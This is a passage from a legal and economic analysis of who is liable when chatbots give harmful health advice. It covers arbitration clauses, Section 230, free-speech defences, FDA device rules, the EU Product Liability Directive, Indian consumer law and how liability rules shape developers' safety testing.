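
Courts may well refuse to apply the cap to a serious injury. The cap covers liability "under these terms", so a user can argue that it does not reach tort claims. California law also forbids contracts that excuse fraud or wilful injury, and sellers cannot disclaim strict liability to consumers for physical injuries. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court struck down a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence because patients need medical care and cannot bargain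 over the terms. OpenAI would reply that nobody needs ChatGPT the way a sick person needs a hospital, but that argument is weaker for users who cannot afford a doctor.

### Arbitration, children and bereaved families

OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions and jury trials. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and can bring individual claims in small claims court. A court would hear a request for an order protecting the public, such as a pause on OpenAI's health products, but only after the arbitration had ended.

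Such a clause binds users only if they agreed to it. In *Rose v. X.AI*, a dispute over subscription fees for the Grok chatbot, a federal judge in California refused on 22 October 2026 to order arbitration. The link to the terms was at the bottom of the sign-up page, below the buttons, and users did not have to tick a box, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The judge followed an August ruling, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, about the same page. These decisions depend on the page's layout, which a company can fix for new users by adding a checkbox. No court is known to have decided whether OpenAI's clause covers an injury from health advice.

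OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. In California, minors can generally cancel their contracts, as can their heirs if they die, but courts have made this harder in arbitration disputes. A court found that a child had not effectively cancelled her agreement with the gaming platform Roblox while she was still using it, according to National Law Review. If a contract lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid, a minor who wants a judge to decide must specifically cancel the provision giving the arbitrator that power, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025). This requirement may matter less for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's terms appear to leave disputes about enforceability to the courts.

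A child's account does not automatically bind a parent. The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel Plaintiff Damien Uhl* (2025) concerns a father who let his 12-year-old daughter open an account with his email address. Roblox could not prove that he had made the account's more than 160 purchases or that his daughter had acted as his agent. Physical harm may also fall outside an arbitration clause. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that a child's injury claims against Character Technologies returned to court after an arbitrator found that the clause did not cover them.

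When an adult user dies, California law usually treats the family's wrongful-death claim as their own, so an arbitration clause that only the user accepted does not bind them. A claim for what the user suffered before death belongs to the estate, and the clause can cover it. Nelson's parents might therefore have to pursue those two claims in different places. (He may have been under 18 when he started using ChatGPT in 2023, but continuing to use it as an adult probably confirmed the agreement.)

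A waiver of liability can have a broader effect than an arbitration clause. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old died on a scuba course after signing away any claim for negligence, and a California appeals court held that the waiver defeated his parents' suit. OpenAI could cite that ruling against Nelson's parents. The parents could answer that OpenAI's terms never clearly say that users give up negligence claims, and that medical advice is closer to the hospital care in *Tunkl* than to a scuba course.

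## Defences from federal law and free speech

A developer could also raise defences that do not depend on its terms of use and would defeat a claim even if wrong advice put the user in hospital. It might argue that Section 230 protects it as an online service, that the First Amendment protects the answer as speech, or that federal regulation of medical devices overrides state tort law.

### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

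Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, usually protects websites from having to pay for harm done by what their users post. The law's key sentence, which Reason quotes, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. But a company loses that protection if it is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain.

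Section 230's protection is strong when other people wrote the harmful words. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook posts had incited violence against Rohingya people in Myanmar, and that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage such posts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 barred the claims even though the plaintiffs described the problem as one of design.

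A chatbot developer could argue that its model learned from text other people wrote and responds only to what the user types. Baran and colleagues make a similar argument about AI tools for writing advertisements, saying that the output depends on the user's input and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

But the verapamil user typed only two drug names and a question, and the model produced the statement that the drugs do not interact. Doctors also learn pharmacology from other people's books, and nobody treats a textbook's author as the source of a doctor's advice. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover a chatbot's own output, though his view does not bind a court.

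The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, in which victims of a share scam alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI to produce their Facebook ads. In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230, The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports. He reasoned that if the scammers had asked for an ad promising huge returns and the tool had written its own sales pitch, the wording "was all Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, he applied Section 230 to claims that Meta's algorithms had merely spread scam ads. In June he dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

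For health advice, the defence probably depends on where the harmful part of the answer came from. Suppose the chatbot finds a web page that wrongly says verapamil and Paxlovid are safe together, and quotes the passage word for word. The developer's defence is strongest here, because the page's author wrote the false statement. It is probably weaker for anything the chatbot adds itself, such as "so you can start tonight".

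It is harder to determine whether a summary of several websites is protected. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site lost its protection because it required users to disclose characteristics such as sex in a drop-down menu, which led to discriminatory housing listings. Under that test, a summary that faithfully repeats an error from its sources may have some protection. If the sources mention the verapamil risk and the summary omits it, the developer's system created the danger.

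In a German case, Google's AI search summaries falsely connected two publishers to scams, partly by confusing them with other companies. The sources the summaries linked to did not make that connection. Techdirt reports that a Munich court ruled the summaries were Google's own content. The ruling applied German law, so it is only an illustration for US courts.

The defence is weakest when the system writes a personal dosing plan. No website author wrote the tapering schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for the woman with epilepsy. She may have supplied her current dose, but that would not mean she wrote the schedule.

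No court is known to have held that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answer, according to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the law early in a case when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content. After ChatGPT falsely connected a radio host with embezzlement, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* on ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*.

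The defence has also become less useful procedurally. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. A company that loses the argument at the start of a case therefore cannot appeal immediately, which Cope (2026) criticises in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. The company may have to go through discovery first. The ruling governs federal courts in the western states, but the coordinated ChatGPT cases are in state court. A defendant who loses a demurrer there can ask an appeals court to intervene but has no right to an immediate appeal.

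### Whether the First Amendment protects bad medical advice

The First Amendment restrains the government, but defendants can also raise it in private lawsuits because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for their words. Published information gets strong protection, and concern for the free exchange of ideas was one reason the publisher of the mushroom guide won. Advice to a particular patient gets less protection, and courts have long allowed malpractice suits against doctors whose only mistake was something they said, usually on the theory that such speech is incidental to professional conduct.

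The Supreme Court has narrowed that theory. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required pregnancy clinics to make certain statements to their clients. The Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It kept more lenient rules for laws that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts and for laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. For instance, a state can require a surgeon to explain the risks before operating.

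The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* 8–1 on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them, had challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, but the Court said that her words do not become conduct because a state calls them treatment. It also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, since a counsellor could help a client accept a gay identity but not try to change it.

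Chiles's counselling consisted only of words, as does a chatbot's answer, so a developer can argue that an answer about verapamil deserves the same protection. But the Court distinguished Colorado's ban from malpractice law, to which the state had compared it. Colorado could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone, while a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty. The Court said such demanding requirements may leave "sufficient breathing room for protected speech".

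The verapamil user who sues for negligence has to prove the same things as a malpractice plaintiff. The passage in *Chiles* does not guarantee that every such suit is constitutional, because the Court was only rejecting Colorado's comparison, but it is the best guide available and it favours the user. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that *Chiles* sharply reduces the power to enforce professional norms. That may be right about professional discipline, but it is less convincing about lawsuits over injuries.

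Other claims are more vulnerable to a free speech defence. A developer could argue that strict liability leaves less breathing room for speech because it does not require carelessness. A ban that applies even when nobody gets hurt, such as Illinois's law on AI therapy, is more vulnerable still. Illinois could reply that its law does not favour one opinion over another. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". States enforcing older licensing laws can also note that the Court described such laws as traditionally concerned with a person's qualifications. Pennsylvania's complaint about a chatbot's false licence number looks safer, because the Constitution has never given fraud much protection.

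All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that it is not, because a language model generates text statistically and does not intend to express anything. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that it is speech, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what AI may tell people.

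The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the chatbot's output was speech and that they could assert their users' First Amendment rights, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. On 21 May 2025, Judge Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, in a ruling that Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises. She let the defendants assert their users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The case settled before the court decided that question.

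Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech may matter less to an injured user than the debate suggests, because a doctor's advice is speech and the doctor can still owe damages for it. The question would matter more if a state banned chatbots from giving accurate information about medicines, because users who wanted that information would have a much weaker constitutional objection if the output were not speech.

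A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. No ruling had been reported by early December.

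A win for OpenAI in the gunman case might not help it much in a health case. Courts are wary of punishing speech for crimes that a listener later commits, and the gunman attacked other people after reading ChatGPT's answers, whereas the verapamil user was hurt by believing the answer.

### When health software is a medical device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intent from the company's statements, its advertising and the product's design. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment therefore helps it argue that the FDA's device rules do not apply, but the FDA can also consider other evidence of intent.

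In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
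4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A hospital program that warns a doctor about verapamil and Paxlovid, and links to the drug label, could meet all four conditions. A consumer health chatbot fails the third because its user is a patient. The fourth condition shows why Congress excluded patients, since it depends on someone with medical training to catch a mistake. CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

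The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did so without public comment and now reads the exemption more broadly. The main change concerns software that gives a clinician a single recommendation instead of several options. The FDA will ease enforcement for some of these tools, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). But McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* says the guidance leaves in place the agency's policies on software for patients and caregivers.

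The FDA also relaxed its policy on low-risk "general wellness" products. The policy excludes products that refer to treatment or specific diseases, so it could cover a chatbot that encourages people to walk more but would not cover one that says whether a heart patient can take an antiviral drug.

DeVerna and colleagues fairly describe current practice when they write that consumer chatbots are entirely outside the oversight that applies to medical devices. The law is less settled, and Lanphear calls the status of AI health tools highly fact-specific and often unclear.

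An injured user cannot sue a developer just for failing to submit its chatbot to the FDA. Lanphear cites *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court left enforcement of the federal device law to the government. The user can still bring ordinary negligence and product claims, and Lanphear thinks a jury might respond to the story of a company that avoided review.

### When FDA approval blocks a state claim

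The federal medical device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury's finding that a design was defective can count as a state requirement. Whether the statute blocks a lawsuit depends largely on how closely the FDA examined the product.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's coronary artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews evidence that a specific device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court noted that such a review took an average of 1,200 hours, and that the maker then needed permission to make any design change that affected safety. The Court held that the patient's claims could not proceed.

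In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue over her failed pacemaker. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the quicker 510(k) process because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That review took about 20 hours on average and did not impose a particular design.

| Status of the chatbot | What the FDA reviewed | State tort claims |
|---|---|---|
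| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of this product | Mostly blocked |
| 510(k) clearance | Similarity to an existing product | Mostly allowed |
| No FDA review | Nothing | Not blocked by device law |

OpenAI is not known to have sought either kind of review for ChatGPT, so it cannot use *Riegel* against the verapamil user or Scott Winters. Even premarket approval would not block every claim, because states can still allow damages claims when a company breaks the federal requirements. A developer that changed an approved model without the FDA's permission could lose that protection.

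Congress could also directly override state liability for AI, but no known federal statute does so for harmful chatbot advice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill's proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge some state AI laws in court and propose federal legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot abolish state tort law on its own.

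In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such a law could help OpenAI in the Florida shooting case, but it would do little against the verapamil user, who is suing over the chatbot's own output.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products, would let people harmed by chatbots sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. As introduced, it would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep stronger protections for users.

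## Liability in the European Union and India

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does what the AI LEAD Act would do in the United States by treating software as a product and making the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect in it injures someone. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot.

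### What an injured person gains

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that ChatGPT is a "software-based service" rather than a product. The directive covers software whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and whether or not they pay for it. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

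The injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", judged by the expectations of the public at large. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test. But the standard is what people are entitled to expect, so a developer probably could not defend a dangerous answer just by showing that most people distrust chatbots. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The developer could not excuse the verapamil answer as unpredictable, because a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

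The directive also helps claimants get evidence, which matters in countries without American-style discovery. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. In variant A of the verapamil case, this evidence could include the conversation log and the developer's tests of drug combinations. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

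This right exists only once a case is in court, so it would not help a doctor who needs to treat the patient immediately. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users the right to access their own health conversations, partly so users can show them to a clinician.

Four other presumptions help claimants, though the company can rebut each of them:

- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
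- **Broken safety rule.** The court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- **Typical injury.** Once the claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes the defect or the causal link too hard to prove even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that it is likely.

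The directive's "likely" standard is easier to meet than the high degree of probability that courts in many member states normally require, though it may sound no easier than the American more-likely-than-not standard. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works.

In variant A, low blood pressure is a typical result of missing the verapamil interaction, so a user who had proved the defect would probably benefit from the third presumption. The developer could rebut it with evidence that the user had already decided to take the pills. A claimant like Scott Winters would find the presumption harder to use, because courts decide what is typical mainly from similar cases and have not yet decided any about blood clots in people whom a chatbot told to rest.

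Contracts and national laws cannot limit what the company owes the injured person, so the $100 cap in OpenAI's terms would have no effect on these claims. The user's own fault can reduce the compensation, but someone else's fault cannot. In variant B, with the figures used earlier ($100,000 in losses, with 10% of the fault assigned to the patient and 40% to the doctor), the developer could owe $66,000 in California. Under the directive, it could owe $90,000 and would then have to try to recover the doctor's share from the doctor. The $90,000 figure assumes that national law compensates people for pain, which the directive leaves to each country.

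### National laws and updated systems

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

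People injured in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot use the directive against a private company. They would have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. They might also have a claim against the state for its delay.

The directive lets a developer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available, but national laws will differ on this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists Germany among the countries that keep it, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A developer whose system missed a slowly developing emergency might therefore have a defence in Germany that it would not have in Finland.

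The old rules still apply to products that were on the market before 9 December, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software at all. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but OpenAI cannot rely on that date forever. A "substantial modification", including one made by a software update, counts as a new product. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

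1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

A new model that answers medical questions differently could meet both conditions, while a redesigned menu would not. Oddly, an update that only made the chatbot safer would not meet the second condition, so its users might remain under the old law. Users would do better to argue that each new model is a new product, especially if the company launches it under a separate name.

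For the products it covers, the directive also partly settles what date to use when judging a system that keeps changing, a question still open in American courts. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and it cannot escape liability by showing that one of its own later updates introduced the defect.

### Whether a false answer is information or defective software

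On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper published a herbal medicine expert's advice to treat rheumatic pain by covering the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

A newspaper reader lost her strict liability claim over wrong health advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The wrong advice did not make the newspaper itself defective, so the publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable.

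The court in *Krone* interpreted the 1985 law, but the new directive keeps a similar distinction. According to its preamble, "information is not" a product, which excludes the content of e-books and media files. The preamble guides courts but does not bind them as the directive's articles do. The articles define a product to include software, with no exception for the information that software provides. ChatGPT is therefore a product, but it is unclear whether a false sentence in its output is a defect.

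A developer would argue that variant A matches the horseradish case because, in both, someone read false advice about using another physical item, believed it and got hurt.

The user could reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composes its text instead of printing what somebody has already written. The verapamil sentence did not exist until the software ran, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Two of the preamble's examples also help the user. It treats traffic data as a component of a navigation system, and says courts should take into account a smoke alarm's failure to give a warning. Navigation systems and smoke alarms can both injure people by giving them wrong information or none.

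| Source of the error | Likely treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Health tip in a printed newspaper | Not a product defect, following *Krone* |
| Drug-interaction table in an e-book | Not a product defect, because the content is information |
| Wrong traffic data in a navigation system | Can be a defect, because the data service is a component |
| Smoke alarm that stays silent | Can be a defect, because its purpose is to warn |
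| Chatbot that quotes a web page word for word | Uncertain, but closer to the newspaper |
| Chatbot that composes its own answer about verapamil | Uncertain, but closer to the navigation system |

The user has the better argument when the chatbot composes the answer. If all such answers counted as information, the directive would treat AI developers as manufacturers but exempt most of what their chatbots do. The comparison with a smoke alarm works best for a dedicated symptom or drug-interaction checker, because a general assistant has many other purposes. As in the American debate over products and information, a user would be safer basing a claim on a missing database check than on one false sentence.

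The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question, but it can rule only after a national court refers a case to it. Its ruling in *Krone* came more than four years after the newspaper published the tip.

### Claims based on fault

*Krone* left the reader free to bring other claims, including one based on fault. If courts decide that a chatbot's answer is information, an injured user would have to bring a fault-based claim under national law and prove that the developer was careless.

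The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A user who loses on the information question therefore also cannot rely on the new EU help with evidence.

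Two German rulings from 2026 could support part of a fault-based claim, because the courts treated AI statements as the operator's own. One is the Munich ruling on Google's false search summaries. In the other, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered a cosmetic medicine company whose website chatbot allegedly described its two doctors as specialists in fields such as plastic surgery when they were not. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, banned the false claims and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

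Neither case involved a medical injury. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots on their websites tell people. That conclusion goes too far for injury claims, because German competition law lets a court ban a misleading statement without proof of fault but requires fault for damages. The rulings could also weaken a user's claim under the product directive, because if the verapamil answer is the developer's own statement, the developer looks more like the author of the horseradish tip, who was not strictly liable.

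### Chatbots that disclaim a medical purpose

EU device law applies to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Such software must undergo clinical evaluation, and the manufacturer must monitor it after release. *Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) points out that a developer can avoid these duties by disclaiming a medical purpose. The developer then also avoids the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The remaining rules do not require evidence that a chatbot's medical advice is safe.

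A disclaimer alone does not settle a product's intended purpose, because the company's advertising also counts as evidence. It is also less useful in a product liability case, where courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and people do ask chatbots about their medicines. But it does make it harder for a user to rely on the presumption that applies when a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule, because skipping a clinical evaluation breaks no such rule if the law never required one. General product safety rules still apply, though they have no specific standards for health chatbots yet.

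Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik want the Commission to clarify that software is presumed to have a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance. This presumption would probably cover ChatGPT Health, which was not available in the EU as of June 2026. It might not cover the verapamil user's conversation, because the user typed only two drug names and a question.

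### India's consumer law

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 lets consumers claim compensation for harm from a defective product or a deficient service. An injured user may therefore not have to prove that a chatbot is a product, and the reasoning in *Krone* would not be enough to defeat a claim under the Act. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, consider the Act's definitions broad enough to cover AI applications, including chatbots that offer medical advice.

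The user would still have to show that the service was deficient, meaning it fell short of what the law requires or what the provider undertook to do. A false statement about a dangerous drug combination looks like a deficiency, but the developer could argue that it never undertook to give reliable medical advice. Its disclaimer might therefore protect it more in India than under the EU directive.

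A bigger problem is that the Act excludes free services, so people on ChatGPT's free plan may have no claim. One promising argument for them rests on *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha* (1995), in which India's Supreme Court held that patients treated for free could bring consumer claims against a hospital that charged other patients. ChatGPT also has free and paying users, though no court is known to have extended that reasoning to a chatbot.

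Dividing the cost between companies could also be difficult. Kumar and colleagues think that if a start-up's health app runs on another company's model, the Act could cover the model's developer as a manufacturer and the start-up as a seller or service provider. But the Act has no rule for dividing responsibility when both contributed to a wrong answer.

The Act has no equivalent of the EU presumptions for complex cases, so the user would have to prove causation without them. As of August 2026, Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts. They suggest that low consumer awareness and the authorities' limited technical capacity may explain this.

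## How liability rules affect safety testing

Liability rules can protect people who never go to court, because a developer that expects to pay for injuries has a financial incentive to find dangerous answers before its users do. The strength of that incentive depends on the rule.

### When testing is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

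Testing a chatbot reduces harm without eliminating it, so a test is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) expresses this condition as x < (p − p′)h, where x is the cost of care, p and p′ are the probabilities of an accident without and with that care, and h is the harm from one accident.

In an invented example, a free chatbot answers 1 million health questions a year, and each answer is worth $50 to the user and $5 to the developer. One answer in 1,000 causes $20,000 of harm, for a total of $20 million a year. A testing programme that costs $3 million a year halves the harm, which prevents $10 million of it and leaves a net gain of $7 million.

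Whether the developer runs the safety tests depends on who pays for the injuries. For now, we assume that the AI system keeps answering every question, that courts make no mistakes, and that everyone with a valid claim receives full compensation.

| Rule | Developer's result without testing | Developer's result with testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $5 million | $2 million | No |
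| Negligence | −$5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | −$15 million | −$8 million | Yes |

Under negligence, a developer that skips the tests owes $10 million for the injuries they would have prevented. If it tests, it owes nothing, and users bear the remaining $10 million of harm themselves. Under strict liability, it pays for every injury either way, but testing cuts the bill from $20 million to $10 million. (It still loses $8 million, which is a reason to stop answering.)

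The example leaves out reputation, which can also push a company to test. But Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why customers may not reward safety. If diners know only how risky restaurants are on average, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for its meals. Similarly, few chatbot users can check which system gives the safest advice.

Shavell's main result is that negligence and strict liability both lead to the right amount of care, but only strict liability makes people consider how often they do something risky. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so they will drive even when they have little reason to. Likewise, a developer that meets the negligence standard can let its system answer riskier health questions without paying for the extra injuries. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a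 court could not observe, such as an engineer looking into an odd test result.

American product liability for defective designs is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because the risk-utility test works much like the Hand formula.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The negligence result depends on courts being able to tell which injuries testing would have prevented. Of the 1,000 people injured by the untested chatbot, 500 would have been injured anyway. If nobody can tell who they are, each person has a 50% chance of having been hurt by the lack of testing. The standard of proof is more than 50%, so all 1,000 lose and the developer saves $3 million by skipping the tests. A proportional rule would fix this by awarding each person half their loss, or $10 million in total. Experts might also be able to tell the two groups apart by rerunning the questions with and without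 a particular safeguard.

Courts can also misjudge whether a developer took enough care. Suppose a developer has tested its system, but courts would still wrongly hold it liable for 20% of the remaining harm, or $2 million. Spending another $1 million on paperwork would prevent no injuries, but it would cut the developer's share to 5% and save it $1.5 million in liability, so the developer spends the money. Shavell finds that this kind of uncertainty tends to produce too much care. A standard that is predictably too low has the opposite effect, because a developer that knows courts will accept a $500,000 set of tests has no legal reason to run a better one.

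Many injured people never sue, often because they do not know that a chatbot's answer hurt them. If only 10% of valid claims succeed, testing costs the developer $3 million but saves it only $1 million in damages. The developer tests only if more than 30% of valid claims succeed, under either negligence or strict liability. One remedy is to multiply the damages. With a 10% success rate, each successful claimant would need to receive $200,000 for a $20,000 injury. But courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

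Legal costs explain part of the shortfall. A lawsuit over a $20,000 injury is rarely worth bringing if it requires both a doctor and a software engineer as experts. Shavell cites estimates that legal costs equal or exceed the compensation victims receive. At that rate, paying the full $10 million to the people still injured after testing would add at least $10 million in legal costs, more than the $7 million gained from testing. Strict liability would compensate those people, but it would cost more than it was worth as a way to make the developer test.

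Test records create a different problem because they can help plaintiffs. Suppose 10% of injured users can win a strict liability claim without the developer's records, and 40% can win with them. An untested chatbot then costs the developer 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. A tested one costs $3 million plus 40% of $10 million, or $7 million. The developer therefore saves $5 million by not testing for errors.

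An OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5 with earlier models is an example of a test record that plaintiffs could use. On urgent health cases, GPT-4o had an error rate of 20.6%, while the standard version of GPT-5 had 1.8% and its slower "thinking" version had 0.4%. Sam Nelson's parents and Scott Winters could cite the chart as evidence that GPT-4o was unreliable in emergencies and that a better system was possible. The chart does not establish what OpenAI knew when Nelson and Winters were using GPT-4o. OpenAI released the underlying test in May 2025, the month Nelson died and two months before Winters's embolism, so lawyers in both cases will want to know when the company first ran it on GPT-4o.

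The law reduces the advantage a company gains by not knowing about its product's risks in two ways. First, in a negligence case, a court can treat the failure to test as careless in itself. Second, federal courts bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, although this rule generally does not cover the test results that prompted the repair. California has a similar rule for negligence, but it does not apply to strict product liability.

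### Firms that cannot pay

A developer cannot pay more than it has. In the example, testing and paying for the remaining injuries costs $13 million under strict liability. A start-up with $8 million would lose everything whether it tested or not, so liability gives it no reason to test. Under negligence, the same start-up could avoid liability by spending $3 million on testing, so it would still test. In Shavell's model, a firm can choose how much care to take. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets are less than the harm takes too little care, and the less it owns, the less care it takes. Under negligence, the firm still takes the right amount of care unless its assets fall far enough below the harm.

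Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its platform, according to Futurism. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. If compensation were $1 million per death, for example, $32 million would cover 32 deaths, provided no other creditor had a claim.

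When a firm cannot pay, injured people look for a richer defendant with some control over the risk. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that defendant was Google. For a small health app, it would probably be the company that trained the model. That company could respond by requiring its business customers to test their apps before release.

### How OpenAI tests health answers

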